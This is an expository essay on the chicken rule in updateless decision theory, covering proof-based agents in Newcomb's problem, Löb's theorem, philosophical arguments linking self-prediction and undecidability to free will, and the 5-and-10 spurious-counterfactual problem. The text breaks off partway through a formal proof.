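# The chicken rule in updateless decision theory, and free will through incompleteness

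## Background: programs that choose, and what can be proved about them

The chicken rule is a clause in the program of an agent that decides by searching for proofs. If the agent's formal system proves that the agent will not take some action, the agent immediately takes that action. The rule comes from work on updateless decision theory (UDT), a theory of rational choice that Wei Dai proposed in 2009 on the forum LessWrong. It bears on an old puzzle about how a program can choose when its code fixes what it will return. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) describe this difficulty for any deterministic procedure in a deterministic world. The procedure will select exactly one action, so it is unclear which other actions it "could have taken", or what the world would look like if it had taken one of them. The chicken rule prevents the agent from proving which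 action it will take, and some writers see this as a model of free will.

### Newcomb's problem as a program

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem. A player faces two boxes. The first contains $1,000, and the second contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take only the second box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already filled the boxes, and it put the million in the second only if it predicted that the player would one-box.

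Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, wrote the problem as a pair of programs. The agent program A returns 1 for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing. The universe program U contains A as a subroutine and returns the player's winnings. The expressions A() and U() stand for the values that the two programs return. In outline, U runs like this:

```
box1 = 1,000
if A() = 1, then box2 = 1,000,000; otherwise box2 = 0
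if A() = 1, then return box2; otherwise return box1 + box2
```

U calls A twice. The first call is the prediction and the second is the act. Since A takes no input, both calls return the same number, so the prediction is always correct. U therefore returns 1,000,000 if A() = 1 and 1,000 if A() = 2. It never returns 1,001,000, which would require the predictor to mistake a two-boxer for a one-boxer, and it never returns 0. Anyone can see this from the code of U without looking at the code of A.

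A has access to the source code of both programs, including its own, through a standard programming trick called quining. Neither program takes input, so A() and U() are constants, just as the thousandth digit of pi is. The puzzle about choice is that the agent must make U() as large as possible, although U() has only one value.

Philosophers disagree about what the player should do. The case for two-boxing is that the money is already in place when the player acts, and the two boxes together hold 1,000 more than the one. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of a close relative of UDT, argues that in a version with transparent boxes, taking both is rational because it guarantees the extra 1,000, even though almost all one-boxers leave with a million and most two-boxers with 1,000. The argument is weaker for the program version, because it requires holding box2 fixed while A() varies,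 and the second line of the code computes box2 from A(). A two-boxer can still fairly question whether any real predictor resembles a second call to the same subroutine.

### What updateless decision theory compares

Causal decision theory, which Soares and Fallenstein call the modern academic standard, evaluates an act by changing the act and holding fixed everything it does not cause. LessWrong's *Updateless decision theory* objects that this makes the decision "magic" in the agent's picture of the world, because nothing causes it, and compares this to dualist theories of free will.

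Causal reasoning can lead to worse outcomes when the world contains copies of the agent. Soares and Fallenstein consider a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical deterministic programs. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. A causal reasoner that assigns probability *p* to the other's cooperation expects 2*p* from cooperating and 2*p* + 1 from defecting. It therefore defects whatever *p* is, and its copy does the same, so each gets 1 instead of 2.

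Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, asks instead what follows from the agent's program returning one output rather than another. The choice determines what every program receives when it calls the agent's program, or a logically equivalent one, as a subroutine. Even a subroutine that returns only the first bit of the agent's output depends on the choice. Dai treats the physical world as a program that runs the agent's program somewhere inside it. Under UDT, the agent picks the output whose consequences, taken over all these places, are best. In the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1, so the agent cooperates. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box yields 1,000,000 and taking both yields 1,000, because the same output fixes both the prediction and the act. Soares and Fallenstein note that the same structure arises without a perfect copy,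 when someone can predict the agent with 90% accuracy.

The agent is called "updateless" because it chooses a policy, a mapping from observations to actions, without first discarding the possibilities that its observations rule out. It then takes the action that the policy assigns to what it has observed. In toy problems like Slepnev's, the agent observes nothing, so the policy is just a single action.

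Dai left open how an agent should work out the logical consequences of its output, and assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that could do it. Slepnev's agent uses proofs instead. For each action *a*, it looks for a proof of some statement of the form "if A() = *a*, then U() = *u*", and it then takes the action with the highest *u*. Soares and Fallenstein point out that this agent has the advantage of not needing to be told where in the world its copies are. If U contains a copy in disguise, the agent has to recognise it in the course of proving the conditional.

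The weakness lies in how formal logic treats the word "if". In the logic that formal systems use, "if P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so it is true whenever P is false. Logicians call this the material conditional. Suppose that A returns 1. Then "if A() = 2, then U() = 1,000" and "if A() = 2, then U() = 0" are both true. In Slepnev's example, it is even true that the other action would have made Santa appear. A system that proves "not P" also proves "if P then Q" for every Q. An agent that ranks its actions by such conditionals is therefore in danger as soon as its formal system proves that it will not take one of them.

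### Formal systems and their limits

A formal system S consists of axioms and rules of inference precise enough for a machine to check every use of them. A proof is a finite sequence of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. The usual choice for S is Peano arithmetic (PA), which has axioms for zero, successor, addition, multiplication and induction. Its language covers only numbers, but logicians can assign a code number to every statement, proof and program, which turns claims about proofs and programs into claims of arithmetic. In this sense, "A returns 1" and "PA proves P" are both sentences of PA. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, distinguishes the sentence "P is provable", which can occur as a line inside a PA proof, from the easily confused assertion, which we make from outside PA, that a PA proof of P exists.

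S is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness implies consistency, since a statement and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent system can still prove falsehoods. The difference matters when an agent does something S proves it won't do. If S proves that A() ≠ 1 and A returns 1, S has proved something false, so it is unsound. Deciding whether it is also inconsistent takes more argument. Slepnev first wrote "inconsistent" at this step and changed it after readers objected.

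A statement is independent of a formal system S if S can neither prove nor refute it. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem establishes that every consistent formal system with a modest amount of arithmetic leaves some statements independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* constructs a sentence G for which S proves "G if and only if S does not prove G". If S proved G, it could also prove that G is provable. That would refute G, so S would be inconsistent. If S refuted G, it would prove that G has a proof when it has none, but a sound system proves only true statements. So if S is sound, G is independent of S and also true.

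Independence is relative to a system. A stronger system may prove G, if only by taking it as an axiom. Similarly, according to one reply in the discussion under Slepnev's post, when PA cannot settle which action an agent takes, the answer may still be a theorem of ordinary set theory, in which people can reason about the agent from outside.

Gödel's second theorem states that a consistent S does not prove its own consistency. The first half of the argument above shows "if S is consistent, then G", and S can prove this implication itself. A proof in S of S's consistency would therefore yield a proof of G, which a consistent S does not have. The theory of the chicken rule relies heavily on a corollary of this theorem. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so if there is any statement that S does not prove, S is consistent. It follows that a consistent S never proves "S does not prove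 X", for any X.

The second theorem also shows that a consistent system can be unsound. If PA is consistent, it cannot refute the statement "PA is inconsistent", so adding that statement to PA as an axiom creates no contradiction, even though the statement is false.

### Proving what a program will do

When an ordinary program halts, its run is a finite list of states, each of which follows from the one before by a fixed rule. PA can prove that each step follows the rule, and these proofs can be combined into a PA proof of the program's output. More generally, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that if a mechanical procedure can decide whether a property holds, PA can prove or refute each instance of it. So if A is an ordinary program that returns 1, PA proves that A() = 1. It also proves that A() ≠ 2, and therefore every conditional that begins "if A() = 2".

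Slepnev's agent avoids this because, unlike an ordinary program, it consults a provability oracle. *UDT with known search order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) describes an oracle that takes a statement from the agent and answers "yes" if PA proves it and "no" otherwise. No computer program could do this in general. A program can search through all possible proofs and stop if it finds a proof of the statement, but if there is none it searches forever.

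PA can confirm a "yes", since there is a proof to check. A "no" means that PA does not prove some X, and by the corollary of the second theorem, PA cannot prove this if it is consistent. So PA cannot verify every step of a run in which the oracle answers "no", and A() = 1 can be true without PA proving it. PA can still prove the output of some programs that consult the oracle, such as one that returns 1 whatever the answer. The chicken rule guarantees that S cannot prove what the agent returns, provided that S is sound.

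One reader of Slepnev's post doubted that an oracle could answer questions about programs that call that same oracle. Slepnev replied that the agent only asks the oracle whether a search for a proof in S would succeed. That search is an ordinary program that doesn't call the oracle, even when the statement to be proved is about an agent that does. S needs only weak assumptions about the oracle, such as that it always gives the same answer to the same question. Nobody can build such an oracle, but Soares and Fallenstein accept this because proof-based UDT is meant to define what choosing the best policy is, not to serve as a practical algorithm.

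### Löb's theorem

The remaining tool is Löb's theorem, which limits what a system S can prove about its own proofs. The theorem says that if S proves "if S proves P, then P", then S proves P. When S is sound, every statement of the form "if S proves P, then P" is true, but S can prove only those for which it also proves P. *Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency* (2025) explains this in everyday terms, replacing S with a policy for accepting claims. If the policy can ever reach the conclusion "if I accepted this claim, it would be correct", it ends up accepting the claim.

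Gödel's second theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem, as Levine notes. If S proved its own consistency, it would prove that "S proves 0 = 1" is false. A conditional with a false first half is true, so S would also prove "if S proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, S would then prove that 0 = 1.

The way a program is written can be enough to make the hypothesis of Löb's theorem hold. Levine's example is FairBot, a program that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma and cooperates if and only if it can prove in PA that its opponent cooperates. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each needs a proof about the other to do so. To see why, let P be "both FairBots cooperate". If PA proves P, each program eventually finds the proof it needs and cooperates. PA can verify this from the code, so PA proves "if PA proves P, then P". By Löb's theorem, PA proves P, and both programs cooperate.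 The theorem can also lead to bad outcomes. If PA can verify that an agent would take the worse of two actions if PA proved that it would, then PA proves that the agent takes the worse action.

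## From 1950: arguments that an agent cannot predict its own choice

Löb's theorem covers cases in which a proof about an action helps cause that action. Philosophers have paid more attention to the opposite case, in which a prediction leads the agent to do something else. The chicken rule builds the same kind of response into a program. Since 1950, several philosophers have argued that such cases limit what anyone can know about a choice in advance, and some have concluded that this leaves room for free will in a deterministic world.

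### Self-prediction

Karl Popper started this debate in 1950 with a two-part paper on indeterminism in physics. He argued against "scientific determinism", the doctrine that someone who knew the laws of nature and the exact state of the world at one time could calculate every later event. Laplace had imagined such a calculator, now called Laplace's demon. Popper required it to be a physical machine inside the world it predicts. According to Takács's 2025 restatement of the argument, *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Popper found a physical and a logical obstacle to such a machine predicting itself, and derived the logical one from Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. He thought the problem extends to predictions about other systems. Once a system learns what the machine has predicted, its behaviour depends on the machine's behaviour. The two then form a single system,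 so the machine has to predict itself. Popper concluded that the universe as a whole is indeterministic, and would be even if classical physics were true.

Michael Scriven made the point without using Gödel's theorems in 1965, by considering a person or robot that is motivated to defy predictions. If a friend tells you that you will order the paella, you can order something else. The main example in Takács, adapted from Richard Holton, reduces this to a simple circuit. A device has a red bulb and a blue bulb, and exactly one of them will light at noon. A computer with complete information about the device, and as much computing power as it needs, must record its prediction at 11:59 by pressing a red or a blue button. A sensor called the Negator detects which button the computer has pressed and lights the other bulb, so the computer predicts wrongly whichever button it presses.

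Whether this refutes determinism depends on the definition. Takács follows Popper in equating scientific determinism with predictability in principle, so one unpredictable event is enough to refute it. Determinism more commonly means that the laws and the present state of the world fix a single future, and the Negator does not refute that. The example stipulates a deterministic universe, in which the laws fix the computer's choice of button and therefore the bulb. Anyone who sees the button at 11:59 and knows the wiring can predict which bulb will light. The argument therefore limits only what the computer can correctly announce from its position.

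Rummens and Cuypers made a similar point in 2010. They argued that the paradox requires a predictor inside the universe and an agent that learns the prediction and acts against it. The prediction can be correct if the predictor writes it down and keeps it from the agent until after the agent has acted. They inferred that the agent is not unpredictable in any deep sense.

Gijsbers replied in 2023 that secrecy does not solve the problem. If the predictor uses an algorithm that the universe can also run, an agent inside the universe can run it on itself and do the opposite of what it returns, even if the predictor is outside the universe. Gijsbers bases this argument on Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually halt. He concludes that perfect knowledge of deterministic laws does not imply complete predictability. Takács overstates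 the result as showing that no deterministic system can ever be predicted, but a simple clock can be. In a 2024 reply, Rummens dismissed this kind of unpredictability as an artificial mathematical construct with no bearing on human agents.

Gijsbers's version is the closest to the chicken rule, because the agent itself looks for the prediction and nobody has to announce it. But the computer facing the Negator makes a prediction that turns out false. A sound formal system proves nothing false, so it makes no prediction about the action of an agent that follows the chicken rule.

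In a 1967 lecture, Donald MacKay extended the argument to people who have no wish to be contrary. He supposed that the brain is as mechanical as clockwork, and that a computer could predict a person's decision from the state of their brain without disturbing it. Learning of the prediction would change the person's brain, so the prediction would be based on a state that no longer exists. A 2011 post on the philosophy blog The Grice Club explains MacKay's resulting test, under which a person is free if there is no prediction of their decision that they would be correct to believe and mistaken to disbelieve. An onlooker could still be correct to believe such a prediction and mistaken to disbelieve it.

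Takács turns MacKay's scenario into a case of self-prediction. Peter uses a computer to calculate his own future decision and reads the result on a monitor. Let L be the laws of nature, S a description of Peter's brain, and P the decision that follows from L and S. When Peter reads P, his brain changes, and its new description S′ includes his awareness of P. His decision now follows from L and S′, and it may be a different one, P′. If he calculates P′ and reads that, his brain changes again. Takács concludes that Peter can never read a prediction that already takes into account his reading it.

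The step from "may be different" to "never" is weak, because a change in Peter's brain need not change his decision. If he means to marry and reads that he will marry, he may be pleased and marry, in which case P′ is the same as P. Whether a correct announcement exists depends on how the agent responds to announcements. When there are two options, an agent who ignores announcements has one correct announcement, an agent who always complies has two, and only an agent who always does the opposite has none.

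*Fixed points and free will* extends this to probabilities by considering an agent that is told the probability *p* that it will act, and then acts with probability *f*(*p*). The announcement is correct if *f*(*p*) = *p*. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a *p* exists if *f* is continuous, which means that small changes in the announcement produce only small changes in the response. For instance, an announcement of 1/2 is correct for an agent that acts with probability 1 − *p*. If an agent instead acts whenever *p* is below 1/2 and otherwise refrains, its response jumps from 1 to 0 at 1/2, and no announcement is correct.

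Self-prediction is therefore impossible for agents with a particular disposition, not for all deterministic agents. Suppose Peter's mind is so firmly made up that he would marry whether or not he believed the prediction. He would then be correct to believe it and wrong to disbelieve it, so he would fail MacKay's test as the blog words it. This is odd, since people do not usually think a choice is less free when nothing could have talked the person out of it.

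Takács draws only a limited conclusion about free will. If free will requires acts that no predictor could calculate in advance, then it is possible only if complete predictability fails. Takács leaves open what else free will might need, and says the paradox does not by itself support any of the well-known accounts.

### Deliberation and prediction

Decision theorists reached a related thesis by asking what an agent needs to represent while it deliberates. Isaac Levi's slogan for it was "deliberation crowds out prediction". Wolfgang Spohn has defended a version since 1976, and his later talk *Foundations of Decision Theory and Free Will* applies it to the free will debate. He holds that a model of a decision must not contain probabilities for the acts the agent is choosing among. His main reason is parsimony. To compare acts, the agent needs to know how likely outcomes are given each act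 and how good they would be. No decision rule he knows of also uses the probability of the act itself.

The standard objection is that other people predict our acts all the time, and we know ourselves better than they do. Spohn accepts that people can predict their later choices by predicting the situations they will face. He also accepts that someone who has found the best act can predict that they will take it, but that prediction results from the decision and plays no part in making it. The principle therefore applies only to acts that the agent is deciding about now.

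Spohn derives freedom from this by picturing the agent's model as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. According to the standard theory of such diagrams, causal relations can be derived from probabilities. If the acts have no probabilities, no arrows lead into them, so they have no causes in the agent's model. He regards this as freedom in the sense that matters to the debate. He also thinks it would be silly to deny that the same acts have causes in an observer's model of the agent, and that those causes may even determine them.

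This seems to make freedom an omission, since one can obtain the agent's diagram from the observer's by deleting some arrows. Spohn replies that the observer can't do without the agent's point of view. People often do what they think they ought to do, so psychologists need a theory of rational choice as an ideal against which to describe behaviour. Working out that theory takes normative argument. Even Laplace's demon, with complete knowledge of the particles, would need a normative perspective to understand what people mean when they discuss what to do. If this is right, observers have to think about norms, but it doesn't follow that the deleted arrows are any less real, and Spohn says they are real. His two perspectives are compatible, but a determinist can accept both and still deny that the agent's perspective shows anything about whether acts have causes.

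Askell (2019), in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, quotes the best-known reply to the thesis, which comes from the decision theorist James Joyce. One argument for banning act probabilities is that an agent might otherwise reason "I am likely to do this, so I should do it". Joyce agrees that such reasoning is always fallacious, but thinks the ban is unnecessary. In his general formula, the expected value of an act is

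```
Exp(A) = sum over states S of P(S || A) × u(o[A, S])
```

where P(S || A) is the probability of the state S given that the agent does A, and u(o[A, S]) is the utility of the outcome of doing A in S. The probability of A itself doesn't appear, so an agent can have a view about how likely A is without this affecting its ranking of A. The reply uses the same fact that Spohn relies on. Spohn infers that the model should leave out act probabilities because they do nothing, and Joyce infers that they are harmless. Neither inference shows that an agent is unable to have them.

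Joyce's reply depends on P(S || A) staying the same however unlikely A becomes. Slepnev's agent ranks its actions by material conditionals, which lack this property, so a belief that is harmless in Joyce's formula can mislead the agent.

Askell defends a different thesis, "deliberation limits prediction", using the example of a machine that predicts people's actions with 99% accuracy. Bob, a rebel, doesn't do something if the machine tells him the probability that he will do it is 50% or more, and does it if the machine gives a lower probability. The machine is accurate about Bob as long as he doesn't see its predictions. Researchers then ask it what he will do after seeing its answer. Three assumptions lead to a contradiction: some process always predicts accurately, some process always does something other than what it receives as a prediction of itself, and someone can connect the two.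 For the halting problem, logicians reject the first assumption. For the grandfather paradox, philosophers usually reject the second and say that a time traveller cannot kill his own grandfather before his parents are born.

In Bob's case, Askell is inclined to reject the assumption of an accurate predictor. The resulting thesis is that accurate prediction is not always possible, even with full information about an agent who decides deterministically. This is weaker than Levi's slogan because it allows deliberating agents to make many accurate predictions about themselves, but broader because it also covers predictions by other people. The case also bears on Joyce's reply, because if Bob enjoys surprising people, their predictions affect how much he will enjoy each option, and he commits no fallacy by considering them. Askell concludes that the thesis may be true without being very worrying,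 since it concerns predictions that causally affect the behaviour they are about.

In the draft *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) challenges the assumption that certainty about a choice gets in the way of making it. Hieronymi distinguishes prediction from decision by the reasons each is based on. Someone who predicts that they will lose a match relies on evidence, such as the opponent's skill, while someone who decides to lose relies on considerations in favour of losing, so no amount of evidence amounts to a decision. Suppose that neuroscientists put a chip in your brain and tell you that they will make you go for a walk at lunchtime. You may be sure that you will go, but to walk intentionally you still have to decide to, for reasons such as the benefits of a walk.

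Many philosophers take this difference to show that an agent must set predictions aside to decide. Hieronymi offers "happy cases" as counterexamples, in which people confidently predict that they will do what they have strong reason to do. An opponent may object that these people know what they will do because they have already decided. Hieronymi answers with a case that relies on testimony. Your best friend is confident that you will adopt a child, and you trust your friend's judgement, so you are confident too. You have not yet decided, because you don't yet see the reasons the way your friend expects you to. As you come to see them that way, you don't need to suspend your belief in the prediction, and if anything you become surer of it.

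The argument rests on separating certainty from what Hieronymi calls imperviousness, which means that your efforts cannot affect the outcome. It is usually unreasonable to deliberate about an impervious outcome, even if it is uncertain, such as a 30% chance that a genetic condition will develop into a terminal illness whatever you do. An outcome can also be certain and still depend on your decision, if you are certain how you will decide. A person deciding whether to adopt must think the result depends on the decision, but need not think the decision could go either way. This is a good reply to anyone who infers "I can't yet know" from "it is up to me". Someone who thinks real deliberation always involves some doubt can still question whether the person in the testimony case is wholly certain.

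In the unhappy cases, the agent predicts that it will do one thing but has reason to do another. Professor Procrastinate has good reason to write a review and knows that he won't. Hieronymi attributes the trouble to the professor's weakness of will, since the adoptive parent also has a prediction but no trouble. An agent that follows the chicken rule cannot have a happy case like the parent's. If its formal system proved that it would take its best action, the system would also prove that it would not take the others, and the agent would then take one of the others.

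### Choice inside a deterministic machine

The computer scientist John McCarthy approached free will by asking what a deterministic machine does when it chooses. McCarthy (2002), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, divides the process into a part that works out the available actions and their consequences, and a part that picks the action with the preferred consequences. He formalised this in situation calculus, a logical language for reasoning about actions. In it, Result(a, s) stands for the situation that results if action a occurs in situation s. A theory of Result gives the consequences of many actions without stating which of them will occur, so it is a non-deterministic theory. McCarthy then adds a rule for what occurs. In outline:

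```
Choose(actor, a1, a2, s) = a1 if the actor prefers Result(a1, s) to Result(a2, s); otherwise a2
In situation s, the actor does Choose(actor, a1, a2, s)
```

McCarthy's example is greedy John, who prefers more wealth to less. Action A1 would leave John with $2 million and action A2 with $1 million. Together with the rule, these facts imply that John does A1. The complete theory is deterministic, but it uses the non-deterministic theory as a computing device. McCarthy thinks people have the sensation of free will because they can introspect on the stage at which they have identified their options.

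On this view, free will depends on how a system works inside, not just on how it behaves. A program that plays noughts and crosses by comparing the consequences of its moves has simple free will, but a program that makes the same moves by looking up each position in a table has none. McCarthy doubted that animals often compare consequences, and proposed an experiment in which an ape moves a lever that sends a prize left or right through six baffles. The experimenter can set each baffle in two ways, and the prize ends up with either the ape or its rival. If practice on 32 of the 64 possible settings let the ape succeed on the other 32 without further trial and error, it would be reasonable to conclude that the ape was predicting how the prize would bounce.

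McCarthy leaves out praise, blame and awareness of one's own freedom, and invites unconvinced philosophers to call what remains "imitation free will". Someone who believes that freedom requires more than one possible future will use that term, since John's preferences and the rule determine what he does. The theory is more useful as an account of what it takes to consider an option one won't choose.

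McCarthy's Result function avoids the problem with material conditionals because it has a value for each action, whether or not the action occurs. His axioms imply that John does A1, but they still give $1 million as the result of A2. Proving that John will not do A2 therefore does not make it provable that A2 would bring him some other amount. However, someone has to supply these values, and in John's case they are axioms. McCarthy says that Result(a, s) is an approximate situation, not a full state of the world, and that inventing the right kind of entity for this role is part of the problem of building human-level AI. Slepnev's agent is not given the values and has to prove the consequences of its actions itself.

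### Undecidability

A problem is undecidable if no program answers every instance of it correctly. Several authors have tried to base free will or autonomy on undecidability, but their conclusions are usually broader than their proofs support.

Nayakar and Srikanth (2014), in *Gödel, Tarski, Turing and the conundrum of free will*, give a short proof that there is no general predictor of agents. They model an agent as a program that receives an input and returns 0 or 1. Suppose that a program called Predict could take the code number of any agent, together with an input, and always return what the agent would return. One could then write an agent R that works as follows on any number *p*:

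```
R(p) = 1 if Predict(p, p) = 0
R(p) = 0 if Predict(p, p) = 1
```

Now let *p* be R's own code number *r*. By construction, R(*r*) differs from Predict(*r*, *r*). But Predict(*r*, *r*) is supposed to equal R(*r*), so Predict cannot exist. This theorem covers the class of all programs and leaves open whether any particular agent is predictable.

Nayakar and Srikanth want to support a much stronger kind of freedom, in which the will causes deviations from physical law. They argue that if a higher law governed those deviations, the agent would still not be free, so there must be deviations from the higher law too, and so on without end. They propose that each level corresponds to a harder class of uncomputable problems, and that a free choice is uncomputable at every finite level. The diagonal proof gives this proposal little support, because R defeats the predictor by following its code exactly,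 without deviating from any law.

Doyle (2022), in *Free Will, Temporal Asymmetry, and Computational Undecidability*, accepts determinism and reinterprets the ability to do otherwise. A person making a choice has not yet acted, so "otherwise" can only mean otherwise than someone expects. Laplace's demon has the strongest expectation, so for Doyle a person has free will if they can do something the demon does not expect. Chaos would not make this possible, because a chaotic system magnifies small errors about its starting state and the demon makes none. Undecidability could, because it prevents prediction even from complete information.

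Doyle argues that people are undecidable systems, drawing on work by Prokopenko and colleagues (2019), who compared formal systems, Turing machines and cellular automata (grids of cells that change by fixed rules). They traced undecidable behaviour to three features: the ability to treat a program as data, potential access to an infinite computational medium, and the ability to implement negation. Doyle argues that humans have all three, because people think about themselves, can form an impression of any natural number, and invented the liar paradox. He acknowledges that his argument is informal and that a formal proof would require an algorithm that accurately represents a human being.

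The infinite medium is the hardest of the three to establish. Doyle calculates that 100 billion neurons, each either firing or not, have 2 to the power of 100 billion possible patterns. This is far more than the roughly 10 to the power of 80 atoms in the observable universe, but it is still finite. A deterministic system with finitely many states must eventually return to an earlier state and then repeat itself, so a demon with unlimited time could answer any question about its future by simulating it. Doyle suggests that continuous quantities, such as the orientation of molecules in the brain, may make the number of states truly infinite, and that a brain is in any case "functionally infinite" over a human lifetime.

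Even for a truly infinite system, Doyle's argument doesn't show that the demon would be surprised tomorrow. Undecidable questions about a program typically ask whether something will *ever* happen. If the program runs in discrete steps, anyone who knows its starting state can learn what it does in the first billion steps by running it that far. What a person will choose tomorrow is also a question about a limited time. The exception is when the demon's prediction reaches the person and the person defies it, which is Scriven's case.

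Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, gives a more formal treatment, defining an autonomous agent as one that has internal states not determined solely by its immediate surroundings, generates some of its actions from its own internal logic, and can read from and write to its environment. The preprint's first theorem is that an autonomous agent able to achieve arbitrary goals must be Turing-complete, or able to carry out any computation a program can. The proof constructs an agent that uses its environment as memory and imitates a universal computer. The three conditions allow such an agent, but an agent can meet them without being able to do this. The theorem relies mainly on the phrase "arbitrary goals", because those goals include imitating a universal computer.

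Azadi's central theorem is that autonomy implies undecidability. Azadi encodes an arbitrary program and its input in the starting state of the agent and its environment, and asks whether the combined system will ever reach a halting state. A method that answered this for every starting state would solve the halting problem, so no such method exists. The proof establishes that the long-run behaviour of Turing-complete systems is undecidable over the whole range of their starting states. Turing's result already implies this for any such system, whether or not it counts as an agent.

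A further theorem is meant to connect undecidability with computational irreducibility, the idea that no method of finding out what a system will do is significantly faster than running it. Azadi tries to prove the theorem by contradiction, supposing that a shortcut exists for every relevant starting state. One could then use the shortcut to check whether some undecidable property holds at time 1, time 2 and so on. But this search stops only if the property holds at some point and otherwise continues forever, so it doesn't decide the question, and there is no contradiction. Ordinary simulation already allows the same search. The proof therefore has a gap, though the theorem might be provable in another way. Azadi also acknowledges that the framework often assumes unlimited computational resources, which no real agent has.

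## The problem by 2011: how an agent's proofs about itself can mislead it

An agent of the kind Dai proposed has to reason about its own output before producing it. This causes a problem that Vladimir Nesov and Vladimir Slepnev worked on in 2010 on LessWrong. Their agents could weigh their options only while they did not know which one they would take, and it was hard to keep them from learning this too early.

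### Controlling a constant program

Engineers usually state a control problem by writing the outcome as a function of some variables, and the task is to find the values that make the outcome best. The Newcomb program U has no such variables. Its two calls to A don't count as variables, because replacing them with A's code leaves nothing in U for the agent to set.

Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, argues that the visible calls to A in U's code are a poor guide to how U depends on A. Suppose the predictor runs a second program, which always returns the same output as A but has different code. An agent that looks only for calls to A will find the line where it acts and miss the line where the predictor fills the box. Rewriting U to take the agent's action as an input makes this worse, because it draws attention away from the prediction, which matters as much as the action. Nesov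 therefore wants the agent to work out from both programs, A and U, how U's output depends on A's.

This seems impossible if both outputs are already fixed. Nesov answers that the agent may still be unable to infer them. The agent usually can't infer whether a statement such as "A() = 1" is true, but it can make the statement true by returning 1. So it can assume "A() = 1" and see what follows about U(), do the same with "A() = 2", and then make true whichever assumption has the better consequences.

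Nesov calls a proved statement that justifies an action a "moral argument". In Newcomb's problem, the moral argument for one-boxing is "if A() = 1, then U() = 1,000,000, and if A() = 2, then U() = 1,000". The agent takes only one action, so one of the two conditionals must be vacuous. If the agent returns 1, the first conditional applies, so the agent also determines that U returns 1,000,000. Nesov named this "ambient control", because the agent affects the world wherever something follows from its output, rather than from one particular location.

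This is a weak sense of "control", since U() was 1,000,000 all along. But when designing an agent, the practical issue is whether choosing this way leads to a high U(), and that depends on which conditionals the agent finds.

### The first proof-searching agent

Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, turned the idea into an algorithm:

```
1. Search all proofs up to a fixed maximum length for theorems
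   of the form "if A() = a, then U() = u".
2. Return the a that appears in the theorem with the highest u.
```

In Newcomb's problem, both theorems the agent needs have short proofs from the code of U alone, so it returns 1. If the search finds no theorem of the right form, the program needs a default, and Slepnev suggested a random action or zero.

If the formal system S is sound, the agent always receives the highest value it found. Let *a* be the action that the agent returns and *u* the value that the winning theorem gives for it. Because S is sound, the theorem "if A() = *a*, then U() = *u*" is true. The agent returns *a*, so U() = *u*. If its search reaches the proof that one-boxing yields 1,000,000, it therefore receives at least that much.

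The rejected actions look possible to the agent, although they are not, for a related reason. Suppose the agent proved both "if A() = 2, then U() = 1,000" and "if A() = 2, then U() = 2,000". U() has only one value, so S would also prove A() ≠ 2, and therefore "if A() = 2, then U() = *u*" for any *u*, however large. If it could search far enough, the agent would find one of these theorems and return 2, contradicting S's proof. A sound S proves nothing false, so this cannot happen, and each action appears to have one definite consequence. Slepnev offers this as a workable meaning of "could" for a deterministic program with complete access to its own code.

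To follow this reasoning itself and prove in advance that it will one-box, the agent would have to prove that no further theorem gives a higher value for two-boxing. The obvious way to prove this is to assume that S is consistent, but by Gödel's second theorem S can't prove its own consistency. A longer proof still exists, because PA can prove the output of any ordinary program that halts. Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, concludes that the most one can hope for is that the agent doesn't find such a proof before it has decided.

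The guarantee covers only the action that the agent takes. A reader of Slepnev's post illustrated this with an agent that relies on estimated probabilities instead of proofs. Suppose that U returns 1,000 if A() = 1 and 5 otherwise, and that a module assigns 99% probability to both "if A() = 1, then U() = 1" and "if A() = 2, then U() = 5". The agent returns 2 and gets 5, which is 995 less than it would have got by returning 1. Yet both statements are true, the first because A() ≠ 1. Slepnev concluded that such a module could be completely truthful and evil at the same time, since a true statement need not be provable.

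### The 5-and-10 problem

A formal system can prove conditionals that are only vacuously true. A spurious counterfactual is a provable "if I do *a*, I get *u*" that holds only because the agent does not do *a*. Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* gives a simple example in which a procedure has to find the best action for a program that always returns Low. The actions High, Med and Low yield 3, 2 and 1. The procedure starts with the best outcome and looks for an action that provably leads to it. If it checks Med before High, it recommends Med, because PA proves that the program does not return Med, and therefore also proves that if the program returned Med, the outcome would be 3.

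That program's output was plain from its code. The 5-and-10 problem is more worrying because the agent's own search for proofs makes its action provable. The universe U returns 5 if the agent takes 5, and 10 if it takes 10. The agent searches until it has found one theorem of the form "if A() = *a*, then U() = *u*" for each action, then takes the action with the higher value. It should take 10, but Benson-Tilsen explains how it might take 5. Every line below is a theorem of PA, and Prov[P] abbreviates the arithmetical sentence "PA proves P".

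```
1.   if A() = 5, then U() = 5
2.   Prov[if A() = 5, then U() = 5]
3. * A finds the proof of "if A() = 5, then U() = 5"
4.   if Prov[A() = 5], then Prov[A() = 5]
5.   if Prov[A() = 5], then Prov[A() ≠ 10]
6.   if Prov[A() = 5], then Prov[if A() = 10, then U() = 0]
7. * if Prov[A() = 5], then A finds the proof of "if A() = 10, then U() = 0"
8.   if Prov[A() = 5], then A() = 5
9.   A() = 5
```

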